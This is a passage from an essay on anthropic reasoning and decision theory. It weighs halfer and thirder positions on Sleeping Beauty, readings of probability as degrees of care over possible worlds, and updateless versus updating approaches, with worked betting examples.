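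A causal halfer can do worse. Suppose that at each waking Beauty can press Left, which pays $3 if the coin landed heads, or Right, which pays $2 if it landed tails. A causal halfer presses Left, because she expects $1.50 from it and only $1 from Right. But always pressing Right would earn an average of $2, since it pays twice on tails. An evidential halfer presses Right. If the prize for Left is $5, though, always pressing Left is best, and an evidential thirder still presses Right because she counts the second tails waking twice.

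A halfer can reply that once Beauty is awake, she should do what is best by her present beliefs and stop caring about Sunday's average. Conitzer accepts that halfers can reply this way, and doesn't think his theorem settles the question.

If the 2020 Dutch book against causal thirders works, it must break one of the theorem's conditions, because someone who maximises her expected total can't accept a sure loss when she could refuse every bet. In 2013, James Shaw had designed another game that thirders lose. Beauty wakes once on heads and four times on tails. Always pressing Left earns an average of $250, and always pressing Right earns $200. But on tails the payoff depends on the combination of buttons she presses over the four days. If a causal thirder assumes that she presses the same button on all the other days, she will calculate that pressing Right today is worth $20 more, whether that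 button is Left or Right. Shaw concluded that the halfer's credence was right.

Conitzer describes a game without a coin to show that the thirder's credence may not be at fault. Beauty wakes three times and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she assumes that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right today raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right today raises her payoff from nothing to $100. So a causal decision theorist presses Right every time and gets $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. Halfers and thirders have nothing to disagree about here, since there is no coin. She loses money because she can't coordinate with herself on other days.

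He then adds a biased coin. If it lands heads, which has a 99% chance, Beauty plays the same game. If it lands tails, she still wakes three times but gets $100 each time she presses Left. Because she wakes equally often either way, her credence in heads should be 99%, and a causal decision theorist with that credence keeps pressing Right and earns $99 on average. If she were mistakenly 99% sure of tails, she would press Left every time and earn $201 on average.

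## Probabilities treated as degrees of care

In the last of Conitzer's games, Beauty earned more by being wrong about the coin than by being right. If the number that guides her choice needn't be accurate, it may not have to be a belief at all. One proposal is that it is a value. On this view, all possible worlds are real, and a probability measures how much an agent cares about what happens in each. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because only the product of credence and utility affects her choices.

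### Dai's four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai (2009) treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds, each of which is a complete history of how things might go. He lists four answers to what the weights mean, all of which he had considered or held at some time. The table applies them to the woman in the house, who before she listened had a credence of 0.9 that the dog was in the shed.

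| What is real | What the 0.9 means | Dai's complaint |
|---|---|---|
| One world | She is 90% confident that the real world has the dog in the shed | Which world gets to be real seems arbitrary, and we know nothing about what picks it |
| All worlds | She is 90% confident that she is in a world with the dog in the shed | Before observing anything, she has no reason to favour any world, but the weights can't all be equal |
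| All worlds, some more than others | The worlds with the dog in the shed are together nine times as real as the rest | Which worlds are more real seems arbitrary, and we know nothing about what decides it |
| All worlds | She cares nine times as much about the worlds with the dog in the shed | Which worlds she cares about seems arbitrary, but perhaps values can be |

Dai mainly worries about where the weights come from. A prior over worlds should represent the state of someone who has observed nothing, but any particular set of weights contains some information. For example, we could treat the history of the world as the output of a computer that runs a random program. Worlds that a short program can produce would then get more weight than worlds that need a long one. But which programs are short depends on the computer, so the weights contain information about our choice of computer. Evolution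 may have built useful information into our genes, but Dai answers that we could trust this only if evolution works roughly like Bayesian updating, and then we would have to ask what prior evolution started from.

He leans towards the fourth reading because it best accommodates arbitrariness, though he admits that it may only give us another hard problem about values. His argument shows how difficult it is to justify a starting credence, but it gives less support to treating starting credences as values. Someone who knows nothing about two racehorses may have no good reason to give the first a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3, but that doesn't make the probability she chooses a preference between the horses.

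A commenter asked why he shouldn't then adopt a "wishful thinking" prior, which favours the worlds where everything turns out as he wants. Dai answered that the commenter presumably cared about other worlds too, and asked whether he would put all his money into lottery tickets if given a conclusive argument that all possible worlds are real. If he wouldn't, he probably already cares more about simple worlds. This reply convincingly describes what most people care about, but it gives no grounds for calling a lottery player mistaken if he cares most about the worlds where his ticket wins.

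### Whether anyone could still be wrong

Scott Garrabrant, whose geometry Demski used, holds the same view of probability and tries to answer this charge. In *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs*, he imagines a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. He cares nine times as much about the worlds where it lands heads as about those where it lands tails. He means that he would rather get a dollar if the coin lands heads than if it lands tails, not that he wants it to land heads.

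Someone who doesn't know that the coin is unfair gives heads 50%. Garrabrant explains her mistake by distinguishing terminal beliefs from instrumental ones, much as we distinguish wanting something for its own sake from wanting it as a means. A terminal belief is a basic weighting of worlds, such as a preference for those with simple laws. An instrumental belief is one she holds because she thinks it follows from a terminal belief. She cares most about worlds where coins go on behaving as they have before, and infers that this coin is fair. Her inference is faulty because she overlooked that Garrabrant chose the coin for a thought experiment, so her 50% is wrong in a way that her preference for simple worlds couldn't be.

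Garrabrant's answer covers bad reasoning, but many false beliefs come from missing information. If she had no hint that the coin was unusual, her estimate of 50% would follow correctly from her weights and evidence. We would call her reasonable but her estimate inaccurate, and the distinction between terminal and instrumental beliefs doesn't explain what makes it inaccurate.

In the comments, Garrabrant also limited the proposal. A reader asked whether he cared as much about worlds where the 10,000th digit of pi is 3 as about worlds where it is 7. He answered that, at least for now, he uses ordinary probabilities for uncertainty about mathematics. Pi has the same digits in every possible world, so he can't divide his care between worlds where they differ. A person who adopts his view therefore still has ordinary credences about mathematics.

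### Branches that all exist

Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, arrived at a similar idea from physics. On the Everett or "many-worlds" interpretation of quantum mechanics, a measurement splits the world into branches, and every possible outcome happens in some branch. Quantum mechanics gives each outcome a number called its squared amplitude, which physicists ordinarily treat as the outcome's probability, following the Born rule. But if every outcome is certain to happen, it is hard to see what these numbers are probabilities of.

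Some defenders of the interpretation say that an observer, Alice, should be unsure which of her successors she will become. Greaves disagrees, because Alice knows that one successor will see a particle spin up and another will see it spin down, and there is no further fact about which one she will become.

Alice still has to make choices that affect her successors. Suppose that if she signs a form, the successor who sees spin up will have to eat olives, which she hates, and the one who sees spin down will get chocolate. If she doesn't sign, neither gets anything. Greaves thinks a rational person cares about her successors in proportion to their squared amplitudes. If spin down has 0.7 of the total squared amplitude, and we count chocolate as +1 and olives as −1, signing is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so Alice should sign.

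Unlike Dai, Greaves doesn't treat the weights as a matter of taste. She rejects equal care for every branch, because branches have no sharp boundaries and so no definite number. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that rational people must use the Born weights. She doubts that they succeeded, because they assume that a rational person is indifferent to how a measuring device works, even though this can affect the branching. But she can't find a plausible alternative to the Born weights, and thinks we could accept their use as a basic principle, as we accept that it is rational to care about our own future selves.

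Greaves also gives Alice an ordinary credence that quantum mechanics is true, and argues that experiments should change that credence in the usual way, even though the theory says that every possible outcome happens. Someone who cares about the spin-up branches to degree *p* will bet on spin up at the same odds as someone whose credence in it is *p*, so a bookmaker can make her lose money in every branch if she revises her belief in the theory by some rule other than Bayes'. Greaves concedes that this argument doesn't work against a person who insists that the result is irrelevant to the theory. Either way, Alice has both a credence in the theory and weights for the branches it predicts, and only the weights measure how much she cares.

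Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, objects that we normally ignore very unlikely harms because we are confident they won't happen, but if every branch is real, somebody will suffer them. Pain in a low-weight branch "is real pain, despite its weight", and Price can't see what entitles us to discount it.

He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg and that surgeons offer to replace it. He then learns that they will copy his whole body and take the copy's good leg, so a legless twin will wake up in another ward. This makes him much less happy about the operation, and hearing that the other ward is in a low-weight branch doesn't seem to help.

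Price thinks choices about branches are like choices about a group of people. A parent may prefer leaving $1,000 to each of seven children over leaving $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh, because equal shares are fairer, even though no child gets less under the second option. In a panel discussion, Greaves answered that the cases differ because Alice's successors are all Alice. Price replied that decision theory concerns what matters to a person when she chooses, and that the people who matter to her needn't be later versions of herself.

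This shows that a rational person could believe in the branches and still refuse to use the Born weights. Price admits that he has no complete alternative, and without one such a person would soon be in trouble. Suppose the woman in the house gave equal weight to a world with the dog in the shed and a world without it, whatever she had heard. Going would always be worth 0.5 × 7 − 0.5 × 3 = 2, so she would walk down the garden whether or not she had heard a bark. She would also have to take every remote danger as seriously as a likely one.

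The objection is harder for Dai to answer than for Greaves, who can at least point to a physical quantity when asked why some real people should count for less than others.

### Anticipation and surprise as bets

In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, Matolcsi (2026) concludes that no definition of probability works for every question. He is sympathetic to the idea that a person's probabilities are just the odds at which she would bet either way, and he cites Carlsmith's essay as an example of the opposing view.

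Matolcsi treats expectation and surprise as bets too, although both seem to involve more than betting. He says that anticipating an event means thinking about its consequences. That is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't, so he is betting his time on it. If he is surprised, he has lost such a bet, because he spent the time thinking about other possibilities.

But how long we think about an event depends on how much it matters as well as how likely it is. An airline passenger who studies the safety card and counts the rows to the exit has spent time thinking about a crash, but she would still be astonished if the plane crashed. Someone who makes no plans for rain on a weekend in Wales won't be surprised when it rains. Matolcsi could correct for this by asking how people would spend their time if every outcome mattered equally, but we would first need to know how much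 each outcome matters to them separately from how likely they think it is.

Matolcsi then asks whether bets for any of three prizes could define a probability. The first is money, but as in the bet on the poisoned sandwich, its value can depend on the outcome, because ten dollars won't buy much if there is hyperinflation. Less obviously, someone who wants to improve the distant future may think a dollar achieves more if humanity has few alien rivals, so her bets in dollars are a poor guide to how likely she thinks aliens are.

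Eating chocolate at once avoids these problems, but it creates another for Sleeping Beauty. At each waking she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a machine's random number between 0 and 1 is below *p*. The machine produces a new number each time. Matolcsi takes her probability of heads to be the *p* at which she is indifferent between the two, judging by what each choice would bring her over the whole experiment.

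The first offer gives her one piece on heads and nothing on tails, so it is worth 1/2. Suppose she thinks that eating two identical pieces, on two days she won't remember, is exactly twice as good as eating one. The second offer gives her an average of *p* pieces on heads and 2*p* on tails, so the offers are equally good when

*p*/2 + 2*p*/2 = 1/2,

which makes *p* equal to 1/3.

Now suppose she thinks that an exact repeat of an experience she has forgotten adds nothing. On tails, all that matters is whether she gets at least one piece, and the chance of that is 1 − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p* − *p*². The offers are equally good when

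*p*/2 + (2*p* − *p*²)/2 = 1/2.

This simplifies to *p*² − 3*p* + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382.

Matolcsi thinks the repeat adds something, but less than the first piece. If it adds half as much, *p* is about 0.354. The upper limit of 0.382 also depends on how the machine uses random numbers. If one number settled both tails wakings, Beauty would get chocolate on both days or on neither, and *p* would be 1/2 if the repeat added nothing.

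This is a good reason not to define Beauty's probability by her choices about chocolate. But all these calculations give the coin a probability of 1/2 before the experiment, and the answer depends on how much she values a repeat and how the machine works. Someone who keeps credences and values separate can easily describe this.

The third prize is a happy planet that appears far away, where nothing on Earth affects it. Matolcsi thinks this brings Beauty's figure back to 1/3. But if the question is whether we are living in a simulation, he would have to specify whether the planet appears inside or outside it. If the question is how many alien civilisations exist, one more happy planet might be worth less in a universe that already has plenty.

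For everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, he still uses probabilities. He understands them as his odds for bets on distant planets, assuming that the world is material and that we aren't in a simulation. The number is useful because it applies to many decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella or invest in farmland. For questions about anthropics or simulations, he refuses to give a probability and asks what the bet is or what he has to decide. A reader objected that winning hypothetical bets and measuring how likely something is seem to be different ideas, even if the same number works for both.

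### Care in place of probability

Matolcsi describes his alternative in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, the last post in the series. If he takes an umbrella, he helps the versions of himself who live where it will rain and inconveniences the others, so he needs to decide how much each of them counts. He doesn't believe some of them are more real than others. He also rejects Garrabrant's suggestion that we care about worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. As a mathematician he finds simplicity attractive, but he is also drawn to worlds that are dramatic, beautiful or good.

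He therefore divides his care among many ways of weighting worlds and the moments in them. He considers all the consequences of his decision and of every decision logically correlated with it, and chooses the act with the best weighted total. Each way of weighting worlds can contribute only a fixed share of that total. If one has a share of 2%, learning that there are a hundred times as many stars as he thought doesn't raise it to 200%. This limit also stops a promise of infinite reward in some strange world from outweighing everything else.

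Matolcsi gives simple worlds only 0.1% of his care for their own sake, but he acts almost entirely as if he lived in one, because the world he observes seems to follow simple laws. To act for the sake of a dramatic world, he would need some odd story in which the best way to influence it is through a world that looks simple. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1%, then divides by four because they are contrived. Simple worlds therefore contribute 0.1% and all the others together contribute about 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4, or 0.025%, so about 80% of his influence is on simple worlds. Further adjustments, such as for how hard it is to know what would help a dramatic world, raise this to about 99%. He admits that the numbers are "kind of made up".

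This calculation has the same form as Bayes' rule, with degrees of care in place of the prior. But the weight he gives the odd stories is hard to interpret as a degree of care. It seems to measure how plausible he finds them, which sounds like an ordinary credence.

### Bigfoot, a bark and a lost dog

Matolcsi imagines a friend who thinks there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. He wouldn't treat this as a matter of taste, like preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate. But if probabilities are degrees of care, the friend merely cares as much about the worlds with Bigfoot next door as about all the others combined, and it isn't obvious why the friend shouldn't.

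The best reply is based on what else the friend cares about. He has looked into thousands of rooms without finding Bigfoot, and he presumably expects the floor to hold him and his keys to be where he left them. If he has the weights that go with those expectations, his 50% is a mistake of the kind Garrabrant described. He probably doesn't have the weights he claims if he walks into the room to get his coat.

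This reply wouldn't work against a friend who really did favour Bigfoot worlds from the start. But he would also be hard to refute if his 50% were a belief, because he might have started from a strange prior. As Matolcsi points out, a world with Bigfoot next door has a very short program on some computer. If the two of them open the door and find an empty room, a belief of 50% was less accurate than Matolcsi's much lower figure. But if the 50% was a degree of care, the friend has learned which kind of world he is in and has no reason to think that he cared about the wrong things.

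Evidence raises a similar problem. A bark increased the woman's probability that the dog was in the shed from 0.9 to about 0.978. If these probabilities are degrees of care, the noise seems to have made her care less about the worlds where the shed is empty, and it is hard to see why it should. Matolcsi has a good answer, which is that evidence changes what she can influence and not what she cares about. Her actions after a bark affect only the worlds where she hears one. Of her total care, 0.882 goes to worlds where she hears a bark and the dog is in the shed, and 0.020 to worlds where she hears a bark and it isn't. The first group therefore counts about 44 times as much in her decision, which is the ratio Bayes' rule gives.

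For this to work, she must already care in the right proportions about worlds where the dog barks and worlds where it sleeps through. If the 0.98 chance of a bark is a credence, she probably got it from years of living with the dog. It is less clear why those years should make her care so little about the worlds where the dog stays quiet. A defender of the view can treat those years as evidence and go back to the weights she gave the worlds before she had any evidence. But those weights are as hard to identify as the prior beliefs they replace.

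People also want to know what is true when they have nothing to decide. A retired teacher might wonder whether Neanderthals sang. Matolcsi could say that the teacher is betting her time, but she spends it thinking about the question because she doesn't know the answer, not betting on the answer she thinks more likely. A better reply is that she wants to find out which kind of world she is in, as a lost traveller wants to know which town this is. That can be a question of fact even if every kind of world exists. But then her guess and her confidence in it look like a belief about where she is, which was Dai's second reading.

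She might also wonder whether all possible worlds are real. She can't express this doubt by caring more about some worlds than others, because the claim is about all of them together. A defender could say that the answer doesn't matter, since she should weigh the possibilities the same way even if only one is real. Her calculations would then stay the same, but if only one world is real, nearly everyone she cares about doesn't exist.

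Suppose the woman's dog has been missing for a year, and she thinks it has only a 2% chance of being alive. She loves it as much as ever and, if asked, would probably say she cares most about the worlds where it is alive. But if probabilities are degrees of care, those worlds get only 2% of her care.

Garrabrant would reply that giving a world more weight is different from wanting it. To find her weights, we should offer her something unconnected with the dog, such as one of Matolcsi's distant planets. If she had to make the planet's appearance depend on the dog being alive or on its being dead, she would choose "dead", and this would not be evidence against her love. Her love is part of how good she thinks it would be to find the dog. When a reader of *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* asked whether caring about happy experiences was one of the weightings, the answer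 was that it belongs in the utility function.

This reply works, but it relies on two kinds of caring, which are the belief and the love that Carlsmith wanted to keep apart. Finding fresh paw prints should change her belief but needn't change her love, and she still needs a number for each to decide whether to keep searching.

Calling both of them care also makes Price's objection harder to avoid. If the 2% is a belief, the woman can stop leaving food out at night because there is probably no dog to eat it. If all possible worlds are real, the dog is certainly alive and hungry in some of them, and to justify stopping she would have to say that the dog doesn't count for much in those worlds.

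## Choosing a policy from a prior instead of updating

Treating probabilities as degrees of care changes what the woman's numbers mean, but she still revises them when she hears a bark. The kind of policy talk that tempted Carlsmith involves no such revising. Someone who adopts it scores each available policy by its expected utility under her prior, picks the one with the highest score, and does what it prescribes for her situation.

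The shed example has four policies, which score as follows with a prior of 0.9:

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Go after a bark, stay after silence | 6.114 |
| Go whatever she hears | 6.000 |
| Stay whatever she hears | 0 |
| Stay after a bark, go after silence | −0.114 |

Going after a bark contributes 0.882 × 7 − 0.020 × 3 = 6.114 to a policy's score, and going after silence contributes 0.018 × 7 − 0.080 × 3 = −0.114. Staying contributes nothing. She can therefore find the best policy by choosing the better act for each observation separately. Updating leads to the same policy, since dividing each act's contribution by the probability of the observation doesn't change how the acts rank.

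The two methods can disagree when what she does after one observation affects what she gets after another. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses Nesov's counterfactual mugging puzzle as an example. Omega, who can predict her perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks her for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives her $100, but only if she would have paid on heads. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45 and refusing has an expected value of $0, so the best policy is to pay. Once she has seen heads and updated, paying costs her $10 and gains her nothing, so refusing is better.

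Dai proposed choosing this way in 2009 and called it updateless decision theory. The wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* presents it as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, which is wanting different things at different times. For example, someone might much prefer $200 in a year and a week to $100 in a year, but take the $100 once the year is up. Someone who sticks to the policy that was best according to her prior doesn't reverse her plans like this.

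Dai's first version used the prior to choose the best response to each observation separately. Suppose a player presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and presses again, knowing each time which try it is. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that she presses red on the other try, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2, so she presses red. Dai's second version compares whole policies and chooses green both times. Unlike the first, it doesn't need a credence about what she does on the other try. But Demski and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect a powerful agent to work out its response to every possible observation in one big computation.

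### Armstrong's Beauties

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, applies this method to Sleeping Beauty without saying what her credence in heads should be when she wakes. He thinks the usual explanations of probability fail in her case. If a probability is a long-run frequency, we have to decide whether to count experiments or wakings. If it is a degree of belief, a well-calibrated person who gives something a probability of 1/2 should expect to be wrong half the time, which could mean in half of her guesses or in half of the experiments. *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions* traces the problem to the word "I" in "I would expect to see", which could refer to Beauty, to her copies, or to some average of them.

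Armstrong points out that Dutch books don't settle the matter, because they depend on how much the copies value each other's money. He doesn't trust intuition here either, because human intuitions didn't evolve to handle duplication or amnesia potions.

He therefore uses only what halfers and thirders agree on, such as the coin's even chances, Beauty's utility function, and the fact that her copies are identical. In the standard experiment, he needs only one further principle, that Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a later decision if her later selves will remember the commitment and share her preferences.

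In another version, no Beauty exists on Sunday to plan ahead. A machine creates one person if the coin lands heads and two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Armstrong adds the principle that how a problem came about shouldn't affect the decision, so these people should choose as if an earlier Beauty had planned for them. For selfish Beauties, he also assumes that two problems call for the same decisions if the copies can reach the same joint decisions in both and each copy gets the same utility from each joint decision. He acknowledges that a causal decision theorist could object to this last assumption because it presupposes that copies decide alike.

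Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much she should pay depends on what she cares about.

| What Beauty cares about | Score of buying at price *x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause, such as making paperclips | ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | £2/3 |
| The total wellbeing of everyone | ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | £2/3 |
| The average wellbeing of her copies | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | £1/2 |
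| Herself, in the "physical" sense | ½(1 − *x*) − ¼*x* | £2/3 |
| Herself, in the "psychological" sense | ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x* | £1/2 |

Armstrong explains the two kinds of selfishness by supposing that on heads the machine is equally likely to create Sleeping Beauty or her double, Snow White, and that on tails it creates both. A physically selfish Beauty doesn't care about the world where only Snow White exists, so she counts the loss on heads with a probability of only a quarter. A psychologically selfish Beauty counts whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person would be exactly like her.

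The price also changes if an average altruist cares about people outside the experiment. With *n* other people, it is £2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*). That is about 57p for one other person and 65p for ten, and it approaches £2/3 as *n* grows. Self-sampling has a similar problem, because its probabilities depend on who is in the reference class.

So the disagreement over 1/2 versus 1/3 has become a disagreement about values. This helps a Beauty who knows how she values her copies, because she can decide what to pay without first deciding what to believe. It helps a selfish Beauty much less, because she must first decide which kind of selfish she is. If she is selfish in the physical sense, she has to score her policy partly by a world where she was never created, which is odd for a selfish person. Armstrong doubts that selfishness is a stable concept.

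His full theory also covers agents who aren't identical. These agents look for assumptions about their joint decisions that come true if they all believe them, which he calls self-confirming linkings. "We will both decide the same way" can be one, but identical agents can't make "we will decide in opposite ways" true by believing it. Suppose each of two Beauties devoted to a cause has an even chance of valuing the coupon at 5p more than its face value. They can still rely on deciding alike if the coupon costs less than £2/3 or more than about 72p, but not in between. So the theory still needs beliefs about what other agents will do, even though it avoids credences about which copy one is.

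### Large universes and early extinction

Nick Bostrom invented the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment to show how strange the self-indication assumption is. In it, physicists don't yet know whether the universe has a trillion observers or a trillion trillion times as many. Before they can run an experiment to find out, a philosopher tells them that the larger number is almost certainly right and offers to bet on it at odds of a trillion trillion to one.

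Armstrong supposes that the smaller universe contains one such philosopher and the larger universe contains a trillion trillion. If the philosopher is a total altruist, his bet on the larger universe makes sense, because a trillion trillion philosophers win it there and only one loses it in the smaller universe. If he is selfish, he bets at even odds. By Armstrong's definitions, though, this is true only of a psychologically selfish philosopher. A physically selfish one would bet like the altruist, because if there is only one philosopher, it is almost certainly somebody else.

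This explains the odds without making anyone presumptuous. But the physicists wanted to know which universe they live in, and they can't learn this from the altruist's odds, because he would bet this way with a prior of 1/2 for each universe. Carlsmith says that when he thinks about anthropics he is mostly asking this sort of question, and that we often can't decide how to bet until we have some picture of the truth.

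According to the Doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out soon. The argument relies on self-sampling, which means reasoning as if you were picked at random from all the humans who ever live. On that assumption, being born this early is more likely if there won't be many more humans. To turn this into a decision, Armstrong imagines two equally likely events, one that would ensure humanity's survival and one that has nothing to do with it. You can choose a coupon that pays £1 if the first happens or one that pays £1 if the second does.

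A total altruist doesn't mind which coupon she gets. An average altruist prefers the second, because if humanity survives there will be more people and her pound will raise the average by less. Suppose each event has a probability of 1/2, and there will be 1,000 billion humans in total if humanity survives and 100 billion if it doesn't. The second coupon is then worth 5.5 times as much to her as the first, so she bets like someone who expects extinction even though she gives survival a probability of 1/2.

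This is a convincing account of her bets. But the Doomsday argument was supposed to be about evidence. Anyone who accepts self-sampling as a rule for weighing evidence can still conclude that extinction is near, and could fairly say that Armstrong has answered a different question.

### The calculator bet

The problems so far come from worlds with different numbers of observers. Paul Christiano gave an example where the number is the same in every world and evidential decision theory (EDT) still goes wrong if you update first.

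You give a mathematical statement X a 50% chance of being true. Your calculator, which is right 99% of the time, reports that X is true. You can now accept a bet that wins you $1 if X is true and loses you $1,000 if it is false. If you were the only person betting, your credence in X would be 0.99 and you would refuse, because you would expect to lose about $9 by accepting.

Now suppose the universe is so large that *N* copies of you face the same decision, and that you care about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99*N* of them see the same answer as you, and if it is false, 0.01*N* do. The copies who see the same answer as you will make the same decision as you.

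| | If X is true | If X is false | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After updating | 0.99 × 0.99*N* × $1 | 0.01 × 0.01*N* × (−$1,000) | About +$0.88*N* |
| From the prior | 0.5 × 0.99*N* × $1 | 0.5 × 0.01*N* × (−$1,000) | About −$4.5*N* |

If you update and then follow EDT, you accept the bet, and would accept it at any odds up to 9,801 to 1. If you use the prior, you refuse any odds worse than 99 to 1, which is what most people would expect from a calculator that is right 99% of the time. Updating goes wrong here because it counts the calculator's answer twice, once in your credence in X and again in the number of copies who bet with you.

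Christiano thinks the mistake is to update before calculating expected utility. He argues that the usual arguments for updating are about how to bet, because they rely on Dutch books or on counting the observers who would see what you see. EDT already does that counting when it adds up the copies. If "belief" means the odds at which you would bet, he concludes, then beliefs are an output of EDT rather than an input. He still uses credences, though. He allows other principles, such as simplicity, to guide the choice of prior, and his own calculation uses a credence of 0.5 in X and the calculator's 99% reliability.

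Several readers objected. One replied that the double count is justified, because the other copies' bets are a further effect of your decision, but that the sum leaves out the copies whose calculators said "false". Suppose all *N* copies follow your lead and bet on whatever their own calculators say. Whether or not X is true, 0.99*N* of them win $1 and 0.01*N* lose $1,000, for a total loss of $9.01*N*. You would refuse however confident you were in X, so updating would do no harm. This is a good answer if everybody gets to bet. But if the bookmaker approaches only people whose calculators say "true", the others have nothing to decide and the sum double counts again.

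Another reader said that this wasn't EDT, because your utility would depend on people in other possible worlds. But Christiano's copies all live in the same large universe, so a single outcome can include all of them.

The most troubling objection is that the argument also seems to apply to learning mathematics. Suppose you give each of two unrelated statements a 50% chance of being true. You prove the first, while a copy of you works on the second and will prove it if it is true. You now think there is a 50% chance that both are true. If they are, your copy will be in the same position as you, and you will each win a bet that both are true. If the second is false, only you will lose. You would therefore risk almost $2 to win $1. But before either of you started, there was a 1/4 chance of two $1 wins and a 1/2 chance of a single loss of almost $2, so this policy loses about 50 cents on average.

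A reader asked whether this means that you must also stop updating your credences about mathematics. Christiano's reasoning seems to imply that you must, at least if you expect people who have proved different things to decide as you do. But you need mathematics to work out which policy is best, and it is hard to see how you could do that without relying on anything you have proved.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

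Anthony DiGiovanni defends combining EDT with updating in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, though he accepts that the combination recommends some odd bets. He thinks critics of the combination assume that a belief is reasonable only if acting on it gives good results, and he sees little reason to accept that assumption.

In Briggs's Dutch book, a thirder who follows EDT loses $5 however the coin lands. DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can bind herself on Sunday, she will bind herself to accept only the first bet. If she can't, then when she wakes she thinks tails is likely, the second bet looks good on her evidence, and turning it down wouldn't undo the first. He thinks she chooses correctly both times from the options she has. The certain loss comes from two decisions she could never make together. He admits that if someone simply insists that every decision should fit the best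 plan from some prior, he can't call them wrong.

He also argues that refusing to update has its own problems. Suppose you are one of ten people in a room. God tosses a coin and puts a red jacket on one person chosen at random if it lands heads, or on all ten if it lands tails. Anyone with a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $5 on heads and costs $1 on tails. You find you have one, and you care only about your own money. If you don't update, you give heads a probability of 1/2 and think the deal is worth $2. But before the toss, you had only a 1/10 chance of getting a jacket on heads, so a policy of accepting was worth ½ × 1/10 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25. If you do update, you give heads a probability of 1/11 and refuse.

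Someone who evaluates whole policies from before the toss will also refuse. So the example is a problem for people who keep their prior but still evaluate one act at a time, not for updateless choice.

DiGiovanni's best argument is that what we believe about the world shouldn't depend on our decision theory or our values. The double count causes trouble only for people who follow EDT and care about their copies. If we avoided it by changing how we update, someone unsure whether EDT is correct would have to set her credence about the coin according to her confidence in EDT, and change it again if she came to care less about her copies. DiGiovanni calls this "bizarrely ad hoc". Carlsmith was similarly surprised that people writing about anthropics adjust their beliefs in order to bet a certain way, when they could just bet that way.

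One reader compared an EDT thirder to a painter with two recipes for purple, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Thinking both recipes are good, the painter adds red twice. DiGiovanni answered that the self-indication assumption and EDT aren't recipes for the same thing, because one is about what to believe and the other about what to do. That's true, but both affect how much Beauty stakes on tails. If she wants the best average result as judged on Sunday, the reader is right that she should count the second waking only once. DiGiovanni denies that she has to want this when she wakes.

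Another reader described a consequence that is harder to accept. A woman can give $10 to charity or spend it on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the same charity. She can also create 1,000 copies of herself in exactly her present state of mind, and she plans to do so only if the ticket wins. There would be 1,001 people in her position if it wins and one if it loses. Under the self-indication assumption, her chance of winning is (0.01 × 1,001)/(0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99), or 91%, so she expects to raise $91 by buying the ticket. Under the prior, she would expect to raise $1. DiGiovanni concedes that cases like this are counterintuitive, but he thinks they are the same in kind as others where EDT recommends an act because it would be good news, and he is willing to accept those.

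In *How to not do decision theory backwards* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that we shouldn't choose a theory because it agrees with our intuitions about what to do in particular cases. He imagines a friend who goes to a casino because it seems obvious that he should play, and then decides that the outcomes where he wins must be more likely. DiGiovanni thinks strong intuitions about a case can help us find reasons, but that we have to judge those reasons on their own merits.

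By this standard, Christiano can't reject updating just because 99% is clearly the right answer in the calculator case. But he also rejects it because the arguments for it are all about betting. DiGiovanni offers an argument for updating that doesn't rely on betting. If you are equally likely to be any of the observers in a world, ordinary Bayesian reasoning leads to self-sampling. If you were also more likely to exist in a world with more observers, it leads to self-indication. A reader complained that DiGiovanni gives no argument for the first assumption. He says only that it is plausible, so he has shown that updating can be defended without mentioning bets, but not that everyone has to update.

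### Seeing the million and leaving the thousand

Carlsmith's example of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes shows that you can follow a policy chosen from your prior and still believe what you see. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and fills the large box only if it predicts that you would leave the $1,000 if you saw that the large box was full. The policy of taking only the large box if it is full and both boxes if it is empty has an expected payoff of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. The policy of always taking both boxes has an expected payoff of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

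You walk in and see the million. If you are following the better policy, you take only that box and leave the $1,000 you can also see. You can still tell a friend that you are rich. You would also bet heavily that the money is there, and you would be astonished if it turned out to be fake. All of this is compatible with the policy, because the predictor considers only which boxes you take.

Carlsmith contrasts this with the view that talk about what is in the boxes only redescribes which boxes you take. Someone who held that view would take the same box. But if we inferred your beliefs from that choice alone, we might conclude that you thought the $1,000 was fake.

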